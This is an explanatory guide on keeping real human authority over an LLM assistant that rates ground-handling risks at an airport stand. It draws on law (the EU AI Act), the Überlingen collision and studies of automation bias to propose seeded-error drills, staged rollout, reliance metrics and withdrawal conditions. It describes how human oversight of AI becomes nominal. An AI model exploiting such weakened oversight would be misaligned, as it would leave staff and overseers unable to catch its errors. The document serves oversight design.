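The assistant and manager roles can be told apart by whether people have to justify departing from the AI's output. In the assistant role, evaluating and overriding the AI was a normal part of professional practice, while in the manager role people could follow the output without comment but had to explain a departure. A recruiting director told the researchers that, once the AI had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". If the duty safety manager feels the same way, authority has moved to the AI, even if the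 manual gives the final decision to a person.

Safety decisions should have reasons, so a company can't pass the test by no longer requiring them. It should compare the work needed to accept a proposal with the work needed to reject one. If accepting takes five seconds and rejecting takes three minutes, a manager with ten doubtful proposals can save almost half an hour by accepting them all. In the human-first protocol, a manager who changes from 4C to the assistant's 5C should therefore have to explain that decision as fully as one who keeps 4C.

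Part of the burden of rejecting a recommendation comes from outside the software. Using identical forms for acceptances and rejections won't help if the station manager telephones after every rejection and never after an acceptance. Reviewers can ask managers what happened after their last three rejections, and senior managers can question some acceptances too.

Lee and colleagues used this test to sort their cases, but did not run an experiment to see whether equal burdens restore people's judgement. The cases for each role also came mainly from one sector, so some of the differences between roles may be due to differences between hospitals, banks and other employers. The test is an easy way to find a problem, but a company that passes it still has to check whether its managers notice wrong advice.

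### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for human oversight, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. For these, the European Commission's *Article 14*, the text as amended in July 2026, requires a design that people can effectively oversee while the system is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
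- remain aware of automation bias, particularly where the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

These duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use it. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

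The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A vendor can put a reminder about over-reliance on the screen at stand 14, but the handler decides how many stands one manager covers. "Remain aware" is also a modest demand, because a manager can understand automation bias and still have no time to open the reports.

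The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Lawmakers postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards had been published, the one on quality management.

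The assistant at stand 14 would probably not be high-risk under Annex III. The annex covers critical infrastructure, but McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists only digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, not airports. Even in the listed sectors, the Commission's draft guidelines exclude systems that only inform. Annex III also covers employment. An assistant that counts near misses by stand is probably outside that area, but one that scored individual drivers could fall within it.

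Annex I covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, if the product needs an assessment by an independent body. In their chapter on products, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count detecting situations that may lead to physical harm as a safety function. An informer does this, but an office system that reads reports is not part of a regulated product such as a tractor or an aircraft. The same warning software might be a safety component if it were built into a vehicle.

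The assistant at stand 14 is therefore probably not high-risk, but two arguments for that conclusion are wrong. The first is that a person makes the final decision. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The second is that the system "is just a chatbot", which IAPP says is not a legal analysis. The company should record its reasons and review them if the assistant's purpose changes.

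McCann FitzGerald also notes a transitional rule, under which Annex III systems already in use before 2 December 2027 stay outside the duties unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A company could therefore install a system in November 2027 and avoid the duties for years. Avoiding them is a poor reason to install a system early, because staff would still face the same hazards.

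Aviation law is more immediately relevant to a ground handler. The ground handling regulation will apply whether or not the assistant is high-risk, and its rules on authority and on assessing changes cover much of what is needed at stand 14.

### What guidance adds

The AI Act reaches aviation partly through a change to the EU's basic aviation regulation. EASA is still working out the details, and none of its drafts currently binds ground handlers. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists two unfinished pieces of work: a formal proposal of November 2025 with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and a third version of its concept paper on AI, released for comment in June 2026. According to the trade publisher Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a second formal proposal will link the general framework to existing aviation rules. EASA's rulemaking plan,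 *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, is also meant to cover areas such as aerodromes.

EASA's conference paper states that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. It also says that a tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output for safety work without that verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

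A false claim of human review is risky. Suppose the handler tells an inspector that the duty safety manager checks every rating, and so skips formal testing of the assistant. If the manager has time to check only nine of 24 ratings, the other 15 were neither properly checked nor produced by a qualified tool.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned Adelard's March 2026 report as research, and it creates no duties. The report divides AI systems into those that give information, give advice, have limited control or have full autonomy. At the advice level, operators must actively accept any suggested action. Adelard considers advice much harder to check than information. A manager can look up whether three of four near misses happened in rain, but not why an AI recommends ten metres rather than fifteen.

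Adelard also describes three degrees of human involvement. With a human in command, the AI acts only on request and on specified tasks. With a human in the loop, a person mediates all or key decisions. With a human on the loop, the person supervises and steps in when necessary. Adelard attributes this division to the EU's AI law, but Article 14 of that law doesn't contain it. Adelard considers a human in the loop the most realistic option for nuclear sites, and suggests a human in command for more critical uses or while an AI is new. A handler could likewise start with the more limited role, running the assistant as an oracle for some months before allowing it to advise.

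| Document | Status | What it means for stand 14 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Law, with high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Binding only if the assistant is high-risk |
| EU regulation on ground handling | Law, applies from March 2028 | Binding on every handler it covers |
| Draft guidelines on high-risk AI | Draft guidance, May 2026 | Help with classification |
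| EASA's proposal and concept paper | Drafts | Early notice of what inspectors may ask |
| Adelard's report | Research for a regulator | Good questions, no duties |

### A person to take the blame

Some critics think requiring a person's approval can make matters worse. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system is involved in an accident, blame may fall on the nearest person, who had little control over what happened, while the system and the company behind it keep their reputations. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447. In both, operators had to make sense of confusing machines under pressure and then received much of the blame.

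Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. As a result, Green argues, the policies give false reassurance about flawed software and let agencies and vendors pass responsibility to front-line staff. On this view, a rule that "a human makes the final decision" can help a bad system get approval.

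Lee and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. They describe an "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers answer for outcomes that the AI has largely decided. Bank staff had to face refused customers without knowing the reasons for the refusal. Some staff knew of circumstances that the software had missed, such as a bankruptcy after a medical emergency or a natural disaster, but could do little to correct the decision.

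The criticism holds for nominal sign-off, and it would apply to stand 14 if the manager had 24 recommendations and time to consider only nine. But removing the manager's name from the form would not help the drivers, who need someone able to keep the tractors back. Green's remedy is to require the institution to justify using an algorithm at all, and to require evidence that people can oversee it before anyone relies on that oversight. A handler can apply this by making its accountable manager sign for the duty safety manager's workload, time to decide, other sources of information and freedom to refuse.

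After an accident, investigators should look at the conditions the manager worked under before they judge the decision. If the manager approved a wrong proposal within eight seconds, investigators need to know whether that was unusual carelessness or the only way to get through the shift. If most managers approve that quickly on busy evenings, disciplining one of them will leave the next one in the same position.

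### When people are too slow

Time also limits which decisions a person can make. A tractor travelling at 15 km/h covers ten metres in about 2.4 seconds. If it crosses a waiting line ten metres from an aircraft's path, the duty safety manager cannot receive a message, understand it and make a radio call before the tractor reaches that path. An automatic brake protects better, and letting a distant manager veto it would defeat its purpose.

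In such cases, people still make the decision, but they make it in advance. Engineers and managers choose the distance at which the brake activates, test it and accept the risk that it will sometimes stop a tractor unnecessarily. Deciding in advance is reasonable for a narrow function with a clear trigger, a response that is almost always safe, and behaviour that engineers can test thoroughly. An LLM that reads free-text reports has none of these features. The brake therefore needs to be separate from the assistant and have its own safety assessment.

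A rule can give a machine priority without letting it act, by requiring people to follow its advice over another person's. Aviation adopted such a rule after a collision in which two pilots received opposite instructions.

### The Überlingen collision

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 of Bashkirian Airlines was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, most of them schoolchildren on a holiday trip. A DHL Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying freight from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on crossing paths, in airspace that the Swiss company Skyguide controlled from Zurich.

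One controller in Zurich was working two positions while a colleague rested, a practice management had tolerated for years on quiet nights. Technicians were working on the systems, so the visual warning of approaching conflicts was unavailable. The main telephone lines were also off, and the backup line was faulty. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried repeatedly to call Zurich, but couldn't get through. Meanwhile, the Zurich controller was busy with a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen.

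Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works by fixed rules. It uses radio signals to track nearby aircraft and, if there is a risk of collision, issues an instruction to the pilots to climb or descend. The systems on two aircraft coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". TCAS does not move the controls. In the terms used for stand 14, it is an unprompted advisor.

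| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller notices the conflict and tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev is starting down, and the Boeing follows its TCAS |
| 29 | The controller, who doesn't know about the TCAS advice, repeats the instruction to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller, busy with the Airbus, doesn't take it in |
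| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at about 35,000 feet, near the town of Überlingen |

The collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft. In the Tupolev's cockpit, the co-pilot had pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, and another pilot answered that the controller was guiding them down. If the crew had climbed, the aircraft would have missed each other.

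The crew had final authority over their aircraft, a clear warning and about half a minute to respond, but no unambiguous rule on which source to follow. Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, reported in 2004 that international and national rules, and instructions from airlines and the manufacturer, were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual treated controllers' instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional aid. The same conflict had arisen in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction against TCAS.

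The International Civil Aviation Organization clarified its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre against it. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

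The rule gives TCAS priority because it coordinates both aircraft, whereas a controller may not know what either crew has just heard. TCAS also reacts within seconds and has one narrow task that engineers can test in large numbers of simulated encounters. The controller takes over again once the danger has passed.

People first blamed the controller, who was nearest to the event. In February 2004, a man whose wife and two children had died in the crash killed him. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide. The managers were responsible for the staffing, the maintenance and the telephones that weren't working, and no controller could have fixed those problems 43 seconds before the crash.

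Stand 14 also needs a rule for conflicting instructions, but a different one. When the assistant proposes holding the tractors and the supervisor wants to send them in, the hold can apply until the duty safety manager decides, because waiting is safe. Waiting for that decision is no longer safe once a tractor is inside the restraint area with an aircraft rolling towards it. Either driving out or staying put could be fatal, and the driver can't obey both instructions. In that situation, the manual should give the supervisor's radio instructions priority over anything on a screen, and drivers should practise following this rule.

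## Testing whether the person really decides

Even if a company gives the duty safety manager enough time, independent information and the right to refuse, it may not know whether the manager would notice bad advice. The company can't find this out from the log, because a manager who accepts 95% of recommendations may have checked all of them or none. It needs to know what the manager does when the assistant is wrong, and what the manager would have decided without the assistant.

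To test whether the person really decides, the company records decisions before staff start using the assistant, runs drills that include wrong advice, introduces the assistant in stages, monitors how people use it, and agrees in advance on the conditions for withdrawing it.

### Decisions without the assistant

For two months, say, managers rate near-miss reports as usual and record the rating, the reason, the time taken and every hazard they find. The assistant rates the same reports, but nobody on shift sees its output. Two experienced assessors then rate the cases blind. Their agreed rating counts as the right answer, since a near miss seldom has an outcome that would prove a rating right or wrong.

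This baseline shows how many mistakes managers make on their own. Suppose that in a later drill, 35% of managers accept the assistant's rating of "remote" for a risk that the assessors rate "occasional". If 10% of managers chose "remote" for similar cases without the assistant, its advice explains only about 25 of the 35 percentage points.

The form should include the answer "not enough information", because people may stop choosing that answer once an AI offers another. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked about small visual details in films. The questions were chosen so that the LLM used in the study nearly always got them wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 3%. In another,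 access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% but raised average confidence from 30 to 76. Paying people for correct answers and fining them for wrong ones helped only a little.

The company can make the same comparison, although an airport stand is very different from a film quiz. If managers choose "not enough information" in 12% of cases before the launch and 1% afterwards, the assistant may have given them the missing information, or it may have given them an answer without that information.

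### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. The company can measure both in a drill with seeded errors, which are wrong outputs that it plants to see whether staff catch them. Suppose managers receive 400 recommendations, 40 of them seeded errors:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 14 | 26 | 40 |
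| Right recommendations | 330 | 30 | 360 |
| All recommendations | 344 | 56 | 400 |

Over-reliance = 14 ÷ 40 = 35%

Under-reliance = 30 ÷ 360 = 8%

Override rate = 56 ÷ 400 = 14%

Companies can easily get the override rate from a log, but it mixes good rejections with bad ones. Three groups of managers could have the same rate and behave very differently:

| Group | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Override rate | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
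|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The managers in the drill | 26 of 40 | 30 of 360 | 14% | 35% | 8% |
| Managers who catch every error | 40 of 40 | 16 of 360 | 14% | 0% | 4% |
| Managers who reject almost at random | 6 of 40 | 50 of 360 | 14% | 85% | 14% |

The override rate also depends on how good the assistant is. If only 2% of its recommendations were wrong, the managers in the drill would override about 9% of all its recommendations, even if they behaved just as before. A falling rate in live work can therefore mean either that the assistant has improved or that managers have stopped checking.

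Forty seeded errors give only a rough estimate of over-reliance, with a 95% interval from about 22% to 50%. Narrowing that to five percentage points either side would take about 350 seeded errors. The true uncertainty is larger if a few managers made most of the mistakes. Four seeded errors each are too few to rank the ten managers fairly, so the company should use the result to judge the arrangement as a whole.

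### Running the drill

The test cases should look like ordinary work. An LLM can write variations on old reports, and experienced staff can remove the implausible ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* used expert-reviewed synthetic cases in a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists. It argues that LLMs let institutions run such tests cheaply before real use.

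The errors should cover each way the assistant can fail. One recommendation might rate a risk a step too low, another might quote an outdated wind limit, and a third might lift a restriction too early. Some errors should be omissions, such as a missing warning. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a study of ten breast-screening readers. Of the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers detected a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it.

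The first cases should contain no errors, so that managers settle into their normal habits. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists ten correct suggestions, then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Sánchez cautions that 12 errors in 40 far exceeds the error rate of systems in clinical use. A drill with 10% errors has a similar weakness, because managers who keep finding mistakes may check more carefully than they would in routine work.

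Training alone is not enough protection. In 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Doctors who received correct advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. Those who received serious errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%, even though they could choose whether to consult the AI. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

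A warning attached to the particular case may help more. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again with errors in three of six cases. Some of the 72 doctors saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings from three different LLMs. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9) than doctors who saw the recommendations alone. A company that copies this idea should also plant some errors marked with a green light, since the three LLMs can be wrong too.

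After the measured part of the drill, managers should practise on more cases and learn after each one whether the advice was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people discuss reasoning questions with an LLM that argued for right or wrong answers. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently right LLM persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the right one persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. Managers get little feedback during normal shifts at stand 14, because most wrongly accepted risks cause no accident that day.

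Seeded errors don't belong in live work. At 35% over-reliance, managers would miss 14 of 40, and one of those could send a tractor in front of an aircraft. Even the errors they catch take time away from real hazards, and staff who know about the practice may dismiss a true warning as a test. Airport security projects fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, but a screener who misses one lets nothing dangerous through. In live work, the company can instead study the assistant's real errors and have a second person review a sample of decisions.

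### Whether the pair does better than either alone

In the 400-case drill, the assistant alone is right 90% of the time. If managers find the right answer whenever they reject a wrong recommendation, they and the assistant together are right in 330 + 26 = 356 cases, or 89%, slightly worse than the assistant alone.

Researchers have found this pattern many times. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems.

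The outcome depended on who was better at the task. In one set of experiments, people alone identified 81% of bird pictures correctly and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

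Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2022–23 studies showed no overall effect. However, *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), by the same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, drew on 420 papers and found a similar pattern for generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but in the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, they fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

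Combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. At stand 14, the assistant could find and count the reports, and the manager could talk to the supervisor and rate the risk. The link between dividing the work and better results is only a correlation, but it is a reason to try that before having the manager and the assistant both rate every case.

A vendor may cite more favorable figures. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, counted 121 of 140 evaluations as positive, but the comparison was with people working without AI. A buyer should ask for scores for the staff alone, the AI alone and the two together.

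Even when the AI alone scores highest, removing the person may be a mistake, because these averages don't reflect how much harm each error does. Suppose rejecting right advice causes 1 unit of harm, from a short delay, and accepting wrong advice causes 50. In the drill, the assistant alone would cause 40 × 50 = 2,000 units of harm, while the managers and the assistant together would cause 14 × 50 + 30 = 730. If managers accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the drill, their review would reduce total harm when more than about one recommendation in 400 was wrong. The true threshold may be higher, since people may check less when errors are rare.

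### Efficiency and rescues

An assistant can make work more efficient without improving the result that matters most. In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (Oveisi and Manjunatha, 2026), 13 people searched for victims in a computer game, with and without an LLM's guidance. With guidance, they rescued more victims per step and earned higher scores, but the total number of rescues did not rise significantly, though the study was too small to rule out a moderate increase. Each request for guidance also revealed the victims' health for five seconds, so some of the gain in efficiency may have come from that information rather than the advice.

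Eye tracking showed that participants looked less at the game and more at the chat window when they had guidance. Experts kept more of their attention on the game and continued to scan it, while novices relied more on the LLM. The "experts" were participants who did well in tests of attention and visual search, not rescue professionals. Oveisi and Manjunatha left testing the effects of wrong advice for future work, so the study does not show whether the experts would have caught an error by scanning the game.

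The company can look for the same difference in its drills by recording whether managers open a source report or call the supervisor before accepting a recommendation. It should also choose its main outcome before the launch. Faster report handling is welcome, but it doesn't show that fewer tractors enter the restraint area.

### One person with an advisor is not a team

Several people have to coordinate at stand 14, but many studies of "human-AI teams" involve one person and one AI. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) reports an audit of 86 papers, all read in full. Of the 74 that had looked like direct evidence from their titles and abstracts, 36 were not. Of 27 studies of one person with one AI, 14 described their results in terms such as "team performance" or "coordination".

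Shi and colleagues contrast two medical studies. In the first, endoscopists judged videos with AI support, which is evidence about how doctors use advice. The second provides evidence about teamwork, with doctors and nurses working with an AI in simulated four-person intensive-care teams. If AI support improves the endoscopists' judgments, that doesn't show that a team would share information better or speak up sooner.

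The audit deliberately covered varied arrangements, so its percentages don't describe the whole field. It also found that LLMs can be unreliable for surveying the research. Four runs of two LLMs, working without the full texts, agreed on how to classify 53 of the papers, but 17 of those classifications were wrong.

Shi and colleagues recommend asking about authority, expertise, stability, visibility and stakes before comparing studies. The same questions show how far a typical experiment is from stand 14:

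| Question | Typical experiment on AI advice | Stand 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may reject the output? | The participant | The duty safety manager or the airport operator, depending on the decision |
| Who knows what? | One person sees the whole task | The supervisor sees the stand, and the manager knows the other reports |
| How long do people work together? | One session | Months of shifts |
| Who sees the output? | One participant, or the paper doesn't specify | The manager, and sometimes the supervisor |
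| What follows from a mistake? | A lower score | Possibly an injury |

The company therefore needs some drills with the whole shift. The assistant could give the manager the wrong end time for a restriction while the supervisor has the right one. Observers then record whether the supervisor speaks up and whether the manager changes the decision.

### What a safety manager can learn from the laboratory

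In an experiment, researchers can randomly give some doctors wrong advice and others right advice, then attribute the difference in scores to the advice. They can't do this with a company's log, because managers may accept advice more often in easy cases.

The size of the effect is less likely to carry over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. Experiments also provide little evidence about habits that form over months. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical study had one session, about 30 decisions, no practice and no feedback on results.

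That may make people look worse at using AI than they would be after practice. When the AI explained its answers and participants received feedback, the person and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two working alone by 0.30 standard deviations, though the interval includes zero. With explanations but no feedback, they fell short by 0.31. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may explain the gap.

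Long studies in real workplaces are scarce. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 studies of human-AI teaming, many set in games, and called for more research that follows teams over time. For now, a safety manager can use experiments to decide what to test, but has to measure the percentages among the company's own staff.

### Going live in stages

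Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, propose assessing aviation AI in repeated cycles. After each cycle, developers either fix the design and test it again at the same stage or move to the next. Their framework excludes generative AI, but a handler can use the same approach for an LLM assistant:

| Stage | What managers see | Condition for moving on |
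|---|---|---|
| Background running | No output | The company knows how often managers and the assistant are wrong |
| Drills | Recommendations on test cases | Managers accept no more than three of 40 seeded errors |
| Weekly review | Recommendations on real reports, after managers enter their own ratings | Reviewers find no serious error that managers accepted in three months |
| A few stands on day shifts | Recommendations during operations, with a second manager available | Managers have time to check them even on the busiest days |
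| All shifts | Recommendations wherever the manual allows them | None, but drills continue twice a year |

The limit of three accepted errors out of 40 comes from an assumed target of less than 20% over-reliance. With three, the upper end of the 95% interval falls just below 20%. Six accepted errors would be a rate of 15%, but the interval would run from about 7% to 29%, so the true rate could still be above the target.

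### Signs of lost judgement

Once the assistant is live, the company can't measure over-reliance directly, because it doesn't know which recommendations are wrong. It can look for changes from the baseline:

| Sign | Possible harmless reason | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Typical approval time falls from six minutes to one, though the reports take four minutes to read | Recent cases were simpler | Compare similar cases, then reduce the number of recommendations per shift or delay each one until the manager has opened the reports |
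| Managers' reasons repeat the assistant's wording | Both use a standard phrase from the manual | Hide the assistant's reason until the manager has written one, and ask for one fact from another source |
| Managers' own first lists contain fewer hazards | Recent changes to the operation were smaller | Have managers analyse old changes without the assistant and compare the results with the baseline |

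Copying is fairly easy to test for. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether software could tell the notes of doctors who had an LLM's help from those of doctors who didn't. The software did little better than chance, so the study found no sign that doctors were adopting the LLM's text wholesale. A handler could mix 30 written reasons from before the assistant's launch with 30 from after it and ask a colleague to sort them. If the colleague gets nearly all of them right, the assistant has changed how managers write, and reviewers should check whether it has also changed how they think.

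### Loss of skill

A manager may use the assistant well and still become worse at working without it. Sánchez found only one direct study of this in medicine. In it, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland did without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

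The 95% interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study was not randomised, so different patients or other changes at the centres may explain some of the drop, and it doesn't show whether the loss lasts. In a separate trial, AI raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8% while doctors were using it. A company that looks only at assisted results could therefore see improvement while its staff lose skill.

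The monthly shift without the assistant gives managers practice but may not include a difficult case, so every three months they should also analyse a few old cases alone. If they found 85% of the known hazards at the baseline, the company would need about 250 hazards in each period to reliably detect a fall to 75%, so it should pool the results of all managers over a year or more.

New managers need a different approach because they have no earlier skill to lose. For their first few months, they can rate risks without the assistant's recommendations while an experienced colleague checks their work. Otherwise, the company may not discover what they can't do until the assistant fails.

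### Conditions for withdrawal

The company should write the withdrawal conditions before the launch, when nobody yet has to defend the purchase. Most of them can end one role and leave the others running:

| Event | Action |
|---|---|
| A wrong output contributes to an injury or puts a vehicle in the path of an aircraft | The duty safety manager switches the assistant off at once |
| In a drill, over-reliance is clearly above the limit | Recommendations stop, but the assistant still answers factual questions and sends warnings |
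| The supplier changes the model | Recommendations stop until managers and the assistant pass the drill again |
| Managers' results without the assistant fall clearly below the baseline | Managers make the first judgement in every case that allows it, and practise alone more often |
| After six months, managers decide no better with recommendations than they did alone | The advisor role ends |

With a limit of 20%, the recommendations would be stopped after the 400-case drill, because even the lower end of its interval is 22%. The safety manager should make the decision to stop them, because an operations manager who depends on the time they save has a reason to wait for one more drill.

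The company also needs enough staff to manage if it withdraws the assistant. If it has cut the evening shift from two duty safety managers to one because the assistant reads the reports, switching the assistant off leaves one person with two people's work. The company should keep the second post until the assistant has been in use for a full year, and afterwards keep a list of trained staff who can cover a shift at short notice.
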